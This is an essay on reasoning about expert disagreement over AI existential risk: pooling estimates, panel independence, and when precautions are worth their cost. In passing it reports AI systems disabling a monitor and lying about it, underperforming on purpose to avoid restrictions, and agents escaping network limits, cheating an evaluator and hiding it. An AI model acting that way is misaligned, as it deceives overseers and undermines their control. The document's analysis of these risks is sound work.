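These results are weaker evidence about belief than they may seem, because the researchers inferred people's beliefs from their choices. Someone who treats a disputed risk as if it were 240 may believe it is 175 and want a margin of safety. Such caution can be sensible when one kind of mistake is worse than the other, but it doesn't change the probability.

Little research deals with AI risk directly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed 89 people before and after they heard Soares argue at Harvard University in March 2026 that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it.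 The newcomers' confidence also rose the most, although everyone had started with similar estimates.

Soares co-wrote the study, and the audience had chosen to come. The moderator raised objections, but Soares was the only invited expert, and nobody ran a matching event with a sceptic as the guest. The newcomers may have responded to the alarming message, to good arguments, or to the last expert they had heard. Field's short written warnings, by contrast, had no clear effect on AI researchers.

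None of these experiments asked people to choose between a sceptic and an alarmed expert on AI, so readers can't assume which way their own bias runs. People on both sides of the debate offer psychological explanations for their opponents' views. *Why They Disagree* records podcast guests who blame complacency on denial of an unsettling danger. Others blame the alarm on a century of stories about robot takeovers, and one blames it on prominent men who fear losing their status as the cleverest people. Any of these explanations could be true of some people without making the risk higher or lower.

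### The case for leaning low

There is also a respectable argument for doubting high estimates more than low ones. If a thermometer in Rome reads −15°C in July, we should doubt the thermometer. Our species has survived for roughly 3,000 centuries, and no invention has yet ended it. An expert who puts the chance of existential catastrophe this century at 20% is making an extraordinary claim, and experts make mistakes, so we should move the estimate towards the lower probability we would have given before hearing it.

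*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* also argues that people whose temperament makes them too pessimistic about catastrophes in general may be especially likely to study them and become domain experts. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, participants who gave high estimates for one kind of catastrophe tended to give high estimates for others. Some of this correlation makes sense, because more capable AI could make biological weapons easier to develop, but it also appeared between risks with no obvious connection.

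This correlation is a reason to suspect that alarmed experts are generally pessimistic, but it would also appear if the less worried participants were too optimistic about everything. It suggests that temperament affects people's estimates, but doesn't show which temperament is closer to the truth.

The argument from rarity can be tested with numbers. Suppose a reader's starting estimate, or prior, is 1%, and the reader trusts it as much as one expert. If both the prior and the expert's estimate are noisy readings of the right answer, the reader should average their log-odds:

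(−4.60 − 1.39) / 2 = −2.99

The alarmed expert's 20% therefore falls to 4.8%. The same method has to apply to the sceptic's 0.1%, which is also far from 1%, and raises it to about 0.3%.

| Trust in the 1% prior | Alarmed expert's 20% becomes | Sceptic's 0.1% becomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20% | 0.1% |
| As much as in one expert | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| Four times as much | 1.9% | 0.6% |

The last row is for a reader who thinks experts are very unreliable on this subject. Greater distrust moves both estimates towards the reader's own prior, which in this example is ten times the sceptic's figure, yet people who distrust experts often end up quoting the sceptic.

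The argument does support a lower overall estimate. Giving the two adjusted estimates equal weight lowers the linear pool from 10.05% to about 2.5%. Including the 1% prior as a third opinion instead lowers it to 7%. Either way, the result is still at least 25 times the sceptic's estimate.

A lower prior would have a larger effect, but it needs a justification. Laplace's rule of succession, a traditional way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, divides the number of past cases plus one by the number of trials plus two. With no extinctions in 3,000 centuries, it gives 1/3,002, or about 0.03% per century. A reader who trusted that prior as much as one expert would lower the 20% only to 0.9%. A prior given the same weight would have to be about one in 250,000 to lower it to 0.1%.

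The 0.03% prior is also debatable. Humanity's survival through 3,000 centuries is mostly evidence about natural dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes, and nobody would be here to count the centuries if humans had died out. The worried forecasters who debated AI risk in 2023 started instead from the extinctions that followed the arrival of humans on most continents, which would give a much higher prior.

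A reader can also easily count a prior twice. An expert who says 20% may already have allowed for how rare such catastrophes are. If that expert averaged in a 1% prior with equal weight, the rest of their evidence must point to about 86%. Averaging the prior in again would shrink the published 20% to 4.8% and give the prior three-quarters of the total weight, when the reader meant to give it half. Likewise, if a sceptic reached 0.1% after including the same prior, their other evidence must point to 0.01%. The reader should therefore find out what each expert started from before adjusting either number. When that isn't possible, it is better to treat 4.8% as the low end of a range than as a correction of 20%.

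### Checks on your own choice

The simplest protection is to decide what makes an expert trustworthy before looking at anyone's estimate. A reader could write down, for example, roughly how much extra weight they will give to knowledge of current AI systems, familiarity with the safety research and a good forecasting record. Robertson's remedy of blinding goes further. A friend could remove the names and estimates from several experts' biographies, and the reader could then decide how much weight to give each expert. This works better for little-known researchers than for LeCun and Hinton, whose opinions many readers will recognise from their careers alone.

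A reader who has already seen the estimates can imagine them swapped, with LeCun at 20% and Hinton below 0.01%. Would running an AI company still suggest that LeCun understands the technology, or would it now seem like a reason for him to exaggerate its power? Would leaving Google still make Hinton seem independent, or would it now make him seem out of touch? If a fact counts for an expert with one estimate and against him with the other, the reader should disregard it.

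Some experimental evidence supports this approach. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence about social issues and the other on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Prompting people to consider the opposite possibility reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Neither experiment involved choosing between experts, but the swap is a similar exercise and takes only a minute.

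It also helps to keep a list of every expert you look up, including those you decide not to rely on. If you list ten experts and settle on the lowest estimate, the table of lowest answers shows roughly how misleading that could be. People tend to give more weight to whatever they read last, so you can read the two sides in one order, write down a provisional estimate, and reread them later in the opposite order. Gowers's experience suggests also noting anything you keep putting off reading.

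The sceptic may still be right even if a reader's weighting fails one of these checks. Suppose a reader gave the sceptic nine times the alarmed expert's weight because the sceptic had two advantages that each seemed worth a factor of three. The linear pool is then 2.09%. If the reader imagines the two experts' estimates swapped and realises that only one advantage would still have counted, the weighting should fall to three to one, which raises the pooled estimate to 5.1%.

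## When one sceptic faces a large panel

Suppose a reader comparing the two invented experts trusts the sceptic three times as much as the alarmed expert, which gives a linear pool of 5.1%. A friend objects that the sceptic is one person, while more than 100 experts contributed to the International AI Safety Report. If 100 experts each said 20%, and the reader trusted each of them a third as much as the sceptic, the sceptic would have only 3/103 of the weight and the estimate would rise to 19.4%.

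The friend is wrong that the panel, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, agreed on 20%. Its members never agreed on any figure. Even if they had, 100 people who read the same papers and test the same AI models would not provide 100 separate pieces of evidence.

### Who wrote the International AI Safety Report

Governments agreed at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, to support a scientific report on general-purpose AI, which can do a wide variety of tasks. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), drew on 96 experts. The second, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared in February 2026 and drew on more than 100. Both summarise research for policymakers without recommending specific policies.

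The experts did very different jobs. Just over 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. Drafts received comments from 24 senior advisers and from an advisory panel whose members were nominated by 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. The nominees "provided technical feedback only", and the writers decided which comments to adopt. The United States nominated a member for the 2025 edition but is not on the 2026 list.

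The 2026 edition carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any writer or adviser, or any government. The 2025 contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Readers therefore cannot infer from a contributor's name on the list how likely that person thinks a catastrophe is.

People on both sides of the dispute helped with both editions. The senior advisers include Hinton and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about losing control of AI. They also include Narayanan, who thinks nobody can validate an estimate of existential risk, and Dietterich, a critic of AI Impacts' survey. Kapoor, Narayanan's co-author, was one of the writers. LeCun was neither a writer nor a senior adviser for either edition. Counting everyone on the list as a vote against a sceptic would therefore miscount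 several prominent critics of high estimates.

### What the panel found about loss of control

In a loss-of-control scenario, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Bengio and colleagues reported in the 2025 edition that expert opinion on the likelihood of such scenarios ranged from implausible to likely. In 2026, they again reported that some experts find these scenarios implausible, while others think them likely enough to deserve attention given how severe the consequences could be. Some consider human extinction plausible.

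The 2026 edition names three conditions for losing control. AI systems must be able to undermine human control, they must tend to use that ability, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity to do so. Experts disagree about how each condition will develop.

Laboratory tests had shown early signs of the necessary abilities. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about it. Others scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions. But AI agents still lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers to copy themselves onto.

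Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. They also found too little evidence to determine whether or how today's behaviour would grow into a serious risk. Their chapter on the subject contains no probability of catastrophe.

These findings give a reader little reason to move from 0.1% towards 20%, or the reverse. A careful survey in early 2026 would probably have found weak laboratory evidence and divided experts whichever figure was closer to the truth, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The findings are more useful for checking particular premises. They refute a sceptic's claim that AI models never deceive the people testing them, as well as any claim made in 2025 that existing models could already escape all control.

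### What later panels added

The finding about current systems soon began to look dated. Bengio also co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a separate body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in August 2025. In its July 2026 preliminary report, the panel (2026) warned that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking. It cited a study in which the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that continues, agents will soon complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks.

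In September, the UN panel published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief on the OpenAI agents that had hacked Hugging Face. According to the panel's web page for the brief, the agents bypassed network restrictions and communicated between runs that were supposed to stay separate. They also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and no human directed the individual steps. Bengio said that the three conditions for losing control had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

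The UN panel partly agrees with LeCun. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, describes the immediate lesson as a failure of basic cybersecurity. The panel worries more that the way companies now train agents can give them aims nobody intended, which they then pursue while hiding what they do. LeCun says the agents did exactly what their makers had asked, but that doesn't fit well with an attempt to hide cheating. He could reply that the training rewarded passing the test and the agents did whatever earned the reward. But alarmed experts call that misalignment, so he would concede much of their point.

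The UN panel still does not estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It neither predicts such an outcome nor treats the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

A third group, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, set out research priorities in the *Singapore Consensus* (July 2026). They describe AI behaviour that undermines human control as a major practical problem for safety testing and an early warning of loss of control. They also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, which is close to LeCun's view.

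### Bengio's own estimate

Bengio gave his 20% estimate in July 2023, four months before the Bletchley summit, so it can't be a finding of the panel that the summit led to. He has ultimate responsibility for the International AI Safety Report, but its disclaimer separates his views from the text. A headline saying that 100 experts put the risk at 20% would wrongly attribute his estimate to the whole panel.

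The text gives a sceptic some evidence that the panel doesn't simply repeat its chairman's opinions. The chairman had put the risk at 20%, yet he took responsibility for a document stating that current AI systems pose no immediate risk of loss of control and that some experts find the whole scenario implausible. He may still have influenced which subjects received most attention.

A reader averaging individual estimates should therefore count Bengio's 20% once and leave out the panel because it gives no number. The panel's text can still help the reader decide how much to trust each individual.

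### Which claims conflict with the panel

A sceptic's very low estimate can be consistent with the International AI Safety Report, but some common reasons for dismissing the risk contradict it. So do some claims by people who use the panel to support a high estimate.

| Claim | How it compares with the 2026 edition |
| --- | --- |
| "I put the risk at 0.1%." | Falls within the reported range of opinion |
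| "No serious expert thinks AI could wipe us out." | Wrong, since some experts find extinction plausible |
| "Research shows that AI will stay under control." | Wrong, since the evidence cannot settle this |
| "We can safely ignore the problem until AI is much stronger." | Conflicts with the finding that managing the risk could take substantial preparation in advance |
| "More than 100 experts agree that the risk is high." | Wrong, since the experts disagree |

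An estimate gets little support from falling within the range of opinion, because Hinton's 10% to 20% falls within it too. The sceptic also has to explain how they can be 99.9% sure of safety when the panel found the evidence inconclusive. A general argument, such as the rarity of extinctions, might do this, but the sceptic can't claim that the panel ruled out the danger.

### A panel that did give percentages

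Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts for probabilities using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with famous colleagues, and repeated rounds can clear up misunderstandings. The study ran three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

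On average, the experts put the chance of catastrophe within five years at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming governments and companies carry on as they are. These estimates show how much a large panel can disagree even after three rounds, though they are not estimates of existential risk.

Saeri and colleagues report that the experts "diverge sharply on how much probability mass to place on catastrophic outcomes". They agreed much more about who would suffer. The researchers counted a rating as a consensus if more than 60% of the experts chose the median on a five-point scale and at least 90% were within one point of it. When the median rating for a group was "extremely vulnerable", the experts met this standard in 81% of cases.

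The study's averages don't show how closely the experts agreed. The 21.5% mean for AI with dangerous capabilities had a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%, but that interval shows only how precisely the study measured the mean. If 50 experts said 1% and 50 said 42%, the mean would also be 21.5%, and the interval would run from about 17.5% to 25.5%, although no expert had given an answer near that range.

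If each of the 18 risks had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and they were all independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this kind of conclusion because catastrophes are probably correlated. For example, a race between developers could lead to both dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks.

The participants may also have been more worried than AI experts in general. Some nominated themselves through a public form. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them completed the survey. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, which may be the ones that worried them most. The researchers acknowledge these possibilities. Even if the panel had agreed on a figure, readers would have needed to make some allowance for who took part.

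### If a hundred experts did agree

Now imagine a panel of 101 experts who each answer yes or no to the same question: is the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 above 1%? The alarmed expert would say yes and the sceptic no. The jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785, shows why a majority might deserve great trust. If each expert has a 60% chance of being right, and they judge independently, the chance that the majority is right is

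P = sum from k = 51 to 101 of C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101 − k)

Here k is the number of experts who are right, and C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k experts from 101. The total is about 98%. It would be 75% with 11 experts and 60% with one.

The theorem implies that if a panel's members are usually wrong, the majority is even more likely to be wrong than each member. If each of the 101 experts had only a 40% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 2% of the time. The experts have to be better than a coin toss on this question, not just competent in general. If the domain experts in the 2022 tournament had voted on whether AI would win an olympiad gold by July 2025, a large majority would probably have been wrong.

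Independence is an even stronger assumption. If an expert is right 60% of the time, their answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, in its favour. If 100 independent experts say yes and one sceptic says no, the sceptic cancels out one of the others, and the combined ratio is 1.5^99, or about 270 million billion to one. No panel's opinion on an unprecedented event could be such strong evidence, even if everyone on it were honest and well informed.

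### Why agreement can add very little

Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he tells them. Once we know what the guru thinks, we learn nothing from his followers' agreement, however many there are. They would have agreed whether he was right or wrong, so each follower's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.

People who learn from a leading expert still add evidence if they can sometimes spot a mistake. If a reviewer always agrees with a correct claim and objects to 20% of false ones, the reviewer's agreement is 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false. If ten such reviewers all agree, and their chances of noticing an error are independent, the combined ratio is 9.3. This is one reason to take a document more seriously after several groups have reviewed it, even though the reviewers started from someone else's draft.

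A large panel can fail even when its experts do some of their own thinking. Suppose each of the 101 experts has a 50% chance of adopting the conclusion of one influential paper and otherwise reasons independently. Both the paper and an expert's own reasoning have a 60% chance of being right. If the paper is right, about 80% of the experts will be right, but if it is wrong, only about 30% will be. The majority almost always agrees with the paper, so it is right 60% of the time, no more often than one expert alone.

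Statisticians use an effective number to describe how much information correlated estimates contain. If n experts' errors are equally large on average and independent, averaging their estimates divides the variance of the error by n. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the average is only as precise as the average of this many independent experts:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

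For 100 experts with a correlation of 0.3, this is 100/30.7, or about 3.3.

| Correlation between errors | 10 experts | 100 experts | 1,000 experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Even if the correlation between experts' errors is only 0.01, 100 experts are about as informative as 50 independent ones. At 0.3, ten experts are nearly as informative as 1,000. Nobody has measured the correlation for forecasts of AI catastrophe, so 0.3 is only an illustration, but there are good reasons to think the true figure is well above zero.

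The same people and evidence appear in several reports. A journalist could describe the International AI Safety Report, the UN panel, the Singapore Consensus and the Delphi study as the work of more than 500 experts. But Bengio chairs or co-chairs the first two and sits on the steering committee of the third. Ben Bucknall, Stephen Casper, Malcolm Murray and Kwan Yee Ng helped write both the 2026 safety report and the Delphi study, and contributed to the Singapore Consensus. They are a small share of the people involved, so this overlap alone doesn't make the reports worthless as separate evidence. The shared research probably matters more. The 2026 safety report and the UN panel both rely on estimates of how quickly the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling. If those estimates are misleading, both reports will be wrong in the same way.

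### How much weight one sceptic keeps

To weigh a sceptic against a panel, we need to know whether the sceptic shares the panel's errors, as well as the effective number. Suppose 100 experts all say 20%, one sceptic says 0.1%, and each person would be equally reliable alone. The table weights each side by the precision of its average. Such weights suit the logarithmic pool, but the table also includes the linear pool because the choice between them remains open.

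| Situation | Weight on the sceptical side | Logarithmic pool | Linear pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone's errors are independent | 1% | 19.1% | 19.8% |
| Panel members' errors have a correlation of 0.3, and the sceptic's are independent of theirs | 23% | 6.4% | 15.3% |
| All 101 people's errors have a correlation of 0.3 | 1% | 19.1% | 19.8% |
| Five sceptics face the panel, with a correlation of 0.3 within each side and none between them | 41% | 2.5% | 11.8% |

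If the sceptic learned from the same papers and makes the same kinds of mistakes as everyone else, the correlation gives them no advantage, and they get 1/101 of the weight as one of 101 similar sources. They gain weight only if they have a different source of information or reason in a way that avoids the panel's shared mistakes. A reader who searched through many experts to find this sceptic should also allow for having picked the lowest estimate.

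Adding experts to one side soon makes little difference to its weight, because they share much of their information. In the last row of the table, five sceptics get 41% of the weight against 100 opponents. The calculation is easy to abuse, although it seems to justify treating the two schools of thought almost equally. Someone could call 100 heart surgeons one school of thought and five quacks another, and give the quacks 41% of the weight.

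Competent people often agree because they are right, so the surgeons' agreement does not show that their errors are correlated. A reader needs other evidence that a panel's members share their errors, such as reliance on one untested theory or earlier forecasts that all missed in the same direction. The 2022 tournament provides some evidence of this kind, since both superforecasters and domain experts underestimated progress in AI.

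A sceptic's argument also counts for more if it challenges an assumption the whole panel shares than if it challenges one expert's timeline. If 100 experts all relied on instrumental convergence to reach a 20% risk of catastrophe, a good refutation of it would undermine all 100 estimates.

### How panels go wrong

The choice of members can push a panel's conclusions in either direction. People who are worried about AI may be keener to take part, just as they are keener to go into safety work, while governments may nominate officials who dislike alarming conclusions. Bengio's institute, Mila, and a British government body did much of the organising for both editions of the International AI Safety Report, though the writing team had full discretion over the content.

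Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, argue that the UN panel's emphasis on catastrophic risk resembles the research interests of some of its best-known members, whose integrity they do not doubt. They object that the panel doesn't explain how it chose its priorities, so readers can't tell whether a subject is prominent because it is important or because of who sat on the panel.

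The 2026 safety report explains that its organisers narrowed it to risks from the most advanced AI, partly to complement the UN panel's broader work. The eight pages on loss of control therefore show that the subject falls within the report's scope, but they don't show how likely its own panel thinks loss of control is.

Cautious drafting can also obscure what panel members think. A large group can usually agree on a statement that experts' views differ, even when many members would privately go further. Tucker and colleagues criticise the UN panel for presenting a "smoothed broad consensus" instead of showing where its members disagree and why. Smoothing can hide strong fears as well as strong doubts, so a bland sentence isn't evidence of either.

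Panel members can also share a wrong assumption about the technology. In a note added to the 2025 edition, Bengio described a breakthrough by OpenAI's o3 model on a test of abstract reasoning. Many experts, including him, had until recently thought it out of reach. The writers had finished on 5 December 2024, and their text was partly out of date before it was published in January. They had underestimated AI, so correcting the mistake would not have moved the panel towards the sceptic.

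### The comparison with climate science

Alarmed experts sometimes compare someone who doubts AI risk with someone who denies climate change. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses published research for governments, concluded that human influence has unequivocally warmed the planet. Anyone who denies this contradicts a definite finding, but the International AI Safety Report contains no figure that a sceptic's 0.1% estimate of AI risk would contradict.

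The IPCC also defines its terms numerically, with "likely" meaning a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. The safety report describes opinion on loss of control without such a scale. When the 2025 edition reported that some experts considered loss of control likely, readers could not tell whether those experts meant 30% or 80%. Tucker and colleagues recommend that the UN panel adopt similar calibrated language and publish competing views where its members disagree.

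The AI safety report has more freedom than the IPCC's summary for policymakers in one respect, because the countries that nominate its advisers have no power to approve its text line by line. Governments approve the IPCC's summary that way, which gives them a chance to weaken statements they dislike.

The IPCC has both underestimated and overestimated the effects of climate change. Its 2007 projections of sea-level rise left out rapid changes in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica because scientists could not yet model them well. The IPCC raised the projections in its next assessment. In the 2007 assessment, it also claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which was far too alarming, and it later withdrew the claim. Neither mistake overturned the finding that people are warming the planet.

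That finding is secure because it rests on measurements that can fail in different ways. A fault in satellite sensors would not affect mercury thermometers, the chemistry of ice cores or deep-ocean temperature readings. If four independent kinds of evidence were each ten times as likely in a warming world as in one that wasn't warming, their combined likelihood ratio would be 10,000, even if every scientist had studied at the same university.

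The evidence on AI catastrophe is much less varied than the evidence on global warming. Nobody has decisively tested the theories about power-seeking, the experiments mostly use a few companies' models, and the surveys largely ask people who have read about both. A panel that agreed on 20% today would deserve serious attention, but far less deference than the IPCC deserves on past warming. A climate sceptic has to explain away a century of measurements, but no comparable measurements exist for or against an AI sceptic's estimate of 0.1%.

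## Decide what to do while the experts disagree

You can believe that your house almost certainly won't burn down this year and still buy insurance. A government can likewise find the sceptic more convincing and still pay for a precaution, because its decision also depends on how bad a catastrophe would be, what the precaution costs and how much of the risk it removes.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

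Let p be the probability of an existential catastrophe and L the loss if it happens. A precaution costs C and removes a fraction r of the risk. If r is 10%, for example, it lowers a 20% risk to 18%, or a 0.1% risk to 0.09%. On average, the precaution prevents a loss of p × r × L, which exceeds its cost when

p > C / (rL)

Suppose r is 10% and the precaution costs 0.1% of L. The threshold is 0.1%/10%, or 1%. With equal weight on the two invented experts, the linear pool (10.05%) and the logarithmic pool (1.56%) are both above 1%, so the precaution is worth taking under either method. A reader who adopts the sceptic's 0.1% unchanged would turn it down. If the precaution costs 0.5% of L instead, the threshold is 5%. The linear pool is still above it but the logarithmic pool is not, so the decision depends on how the reader averages the estimates.

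Even small fractions of L can be a lot of money. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values a life at $10 million, in line with the figures US agencies use when setting safety rules. If L is $10 million per American and excludes future generations, the two precautions cost $10,000 and $50,000 per person. Spread over ten years, they would cost about 1.2% and 5.9% of US GDP each year.

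The table shows who would accept a precaution that removes a tenth of the risk, at various costs.

| Cost per person | Threshold | Sceptic (0.1%) | Logarithmic pool (1.56%) | Linear pool (10.05%) | Alarmed expert (20%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $500 | 0.05% | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| $10,000 | 1% | Refuse | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| $50,000 | 5% | Refuse | Refuse | Accept | Accept |
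| $150,000 | 15% | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Accept |
| $250,000 | 25% | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The choice of expert matters only when the threshold lies between their estimates. Both experts would accept this precaution if it cost less than $1,000 a person, and both would refuse it above $200,000. Between those costs, the decision also depends on how much weight each expert gets. At a threshold of 5%, a reader who uses the linear pool would refuse the precaution only if the sceptic had more than 75% of the weight. With the logarithmic pool, the reader would refuse it if the sceptic had more than 28%.

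People can also disagree about r. If the $10,000 precaution removed only 2% of the risk, its threshold would rise from 1% to 5%. Someone who refuses a precaution may therefore agree with the alarmed expert about the danger but doubt that the precaution would work.

### If the sceptic turns out to be wrong

A common argument for precaution is that wrongly trusting the sceptic is worse than wrongly trusting the alarmed expert. A government that adopts unnecessary rules wastes money but can repeal them later, whereas a catastrophe may leave nobody to correct the mistake. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, expect any AI takeover to be irreversible because AI's abilities would grow much faster than people's.

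L already includes the size of the loss, so that size is not a reason to raise p as well. Someone who rounds 1.56% up to 10% to be safe, and then multiplies by the full loss, has counted the size of the loss twice. However, irreversibility is a reason to keep options open. A government that holds back a risky system this year can still release it next year, but nobody can undo an extinction. Delay is worth more when people can use the time to learn how dangerous the system is.

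But delay can also do permanent harm. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers a scenario in which AI halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year. In that scenario, an extra 0.5% of the population would die for each year of delay. If we count every death equally, C is 0.5% of L. A year's delay would then have to remove at least 5% of the risk to be worthwhile if p is 10.05%, and at least 32% if p is 1.56%. If the sceptic's 0.1% is right, the delay would not be worthwhile even if it removed all of the risk.

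### What else precaution can cost

Some drawbacks of precaution are political. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan object to measures that restrict people because of harms that have not yet happened, place the burden on companies instead of the people who misuse their products, or bypass normal lawmaking. They compare AI with nuclear weapons. Stopping the spread of those weapons has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation, even though inspectors could focus on enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. Methods for building AI are widely known, so a government trying to keep powerful models out of circulation would need ever more control over what people publish and sell.

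Such powers can outlast the reason for them. Kapoor and Narayanan write that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Online banking and shopping now depend on encryption. The courts and later governments rolled back those restrictions, so a bad rule can be reversed, but there is no guarantee that it will be.

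Restrictions can also concentrate power. If only a few companies may build advanced AI, they and the governments that license them gain great influence over everyone else. Suppose a licensing scheme removes a tenth of the risk but has a 1% chance of leading to a permanent tyranny as bad as the catastrophe. C is then at least 1% of L, and the threshold is at least 10%. The linear pool of 10.05% would barely justify the scheme, and the logarithmic pool would not.

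These objections are strong against permanent controls but weaker against short ones. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes right and that a brief restriction can give defenders time to prepare. But they believe defenders can gain only a few months this way, because publicly available models soon catch up with the best ones.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) also objects to restrictions on principle, arguing that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A defender of restrictions could reply that building dangerous AI also imposes a risk of death on people who reasonably object to it. The principle therefore doesn't settle the matter by itself, but it is a good reason to start with measures that restrict nobody.

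### Tiny probabilities and enormous losses

Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God however unlikely his existence, because the possible reward is infinite. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that multiplying the probability of extinction by the loss it would cause can lead to similar reasoning. Some people include all the lives that might follow ours in the loss, L. As L grows without limit, the threshold C/(rL) falls towards zero, and any precaution seems worthwhile at any probability.

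This is a good objection to using an infinite or astronomical L, but none of the calculations above uses one. They count only people alive today, and value their lives at the rate governments already use for road safety and pollution. A probability between 1% and 20% also isn't tiny. A 1% chance is a little higher than the chance of seven heads in a row with a fair coin. Jones points out that Covid-19 had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and that Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response. Whether or not that was the right amount, it shows that people take risks of this size seriously.

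The probability of catastrophe matters a great deal here, unlike in Pascal's wager, where the reward is so large that the probability hardly affects the decision. A precaution with a threshold of 1% is worth taking if the risk is 10% but not if it is 0.1%.

The objection may still apply to individual measures, because their value depends on p × r. If the risk (p) is 10% and a small research grant removes one millionth of it (r), the grant has a one in ten million chance of preventing the catastrophe. It could still be worth funding if it is cheap, but an estimate of r that small is little more than a guess, and a slightly optimistic guess could justify almost any grant.

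### Precautions that make things worse

A restriction meant to reduce the risk might increase it, in which case r is negative. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this is likely if governments allow only a few companies to build powerful AI. Many products would then depend on the same models and share their weaknesses, just as Windows computers shared the flaws that let worms spread in the 2000s. Only those companies' researchers could study the most advanced systems closely. Society might also neglect other defences and be unprepared if someone stole a model or found a cheap way to build one.

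Suppose a restriction is equally likely to remove 20% of the risk or to add 20% to it. The average r is zero, so no probability of catastrophe, however high, would justify the restriction. If there is a 75% chance that it helps and a 25% chance that it does harm, r averages 10%, and the earlier thresholds apply. The higher a reader's p, the more reason they have to check whether a proposal would work.

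If the risk is as hard to estimate as Narayanan and Kapoor think, it is also hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it. Their argument is a reason to examine each restriction separately, but not to assume that all of them backfire.

### What economic models add

Economists have tried to calculate how much a society should spend on reducing the risk, and how much risk it should accept in return for AI's benefits. Jones considers a one-off risk at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and each year's worth of GDP spent halves what is left of that removable half. In his model, the optimal spending is zero at the sceptic's risk of 0.1%, 8.3% of GDP every year at 0.5%, 15.8% at 1% and 23.2% at 2%. Across 10 million simulations with risks between 0% and 2%, optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of them.

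These percentages are hard to reconcile with a value of $10 million a life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person, and in the model this lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000, and the threshold formula gives a break-even risk of about 4%. The model seems to compare the value of a person's whole remaining life with one year's spending, although the spending lasts ten years.

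Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and suggested at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year in the United States. Over ten years, that is about $8,500 a person. If the money removed 10% of the risk, the threshold would be 0.85%. Under Jones's assumptions about effectiveness, it would remove about 3% of the risk, which raises the threshold to about 2.5%. The linear pool is above both thresholds, but the logarithmic pool is above only the lower one.

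The models of acceptable risk disagree even more. Their results depend heavily on risk aversion, which in these models measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. At a risk aversion of 1, doubling someone's income always adds the same amount to their well-being. At 2, well-being can't rise above a fixed limit however rich people get, so growth is a weaker reason to risk everyone's lives. Jones assumes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, and Growiec and Prettner's figures below assume 30%.

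| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
| --- | --- |
| Jones, risk aversion close to 1 | 35% |
| Jones, risk aversion 2 | 4.9% |
| Jones, risk aversion 2, and AI halves the death rate | 29% |
| Growiec and Prettner, risk aversion 1 | 45% |
| Growiec and Prettner, risk aversion 1.5 | 0.28% |
| Growiec and Prettner, risk aversion 2 | 0.001% |

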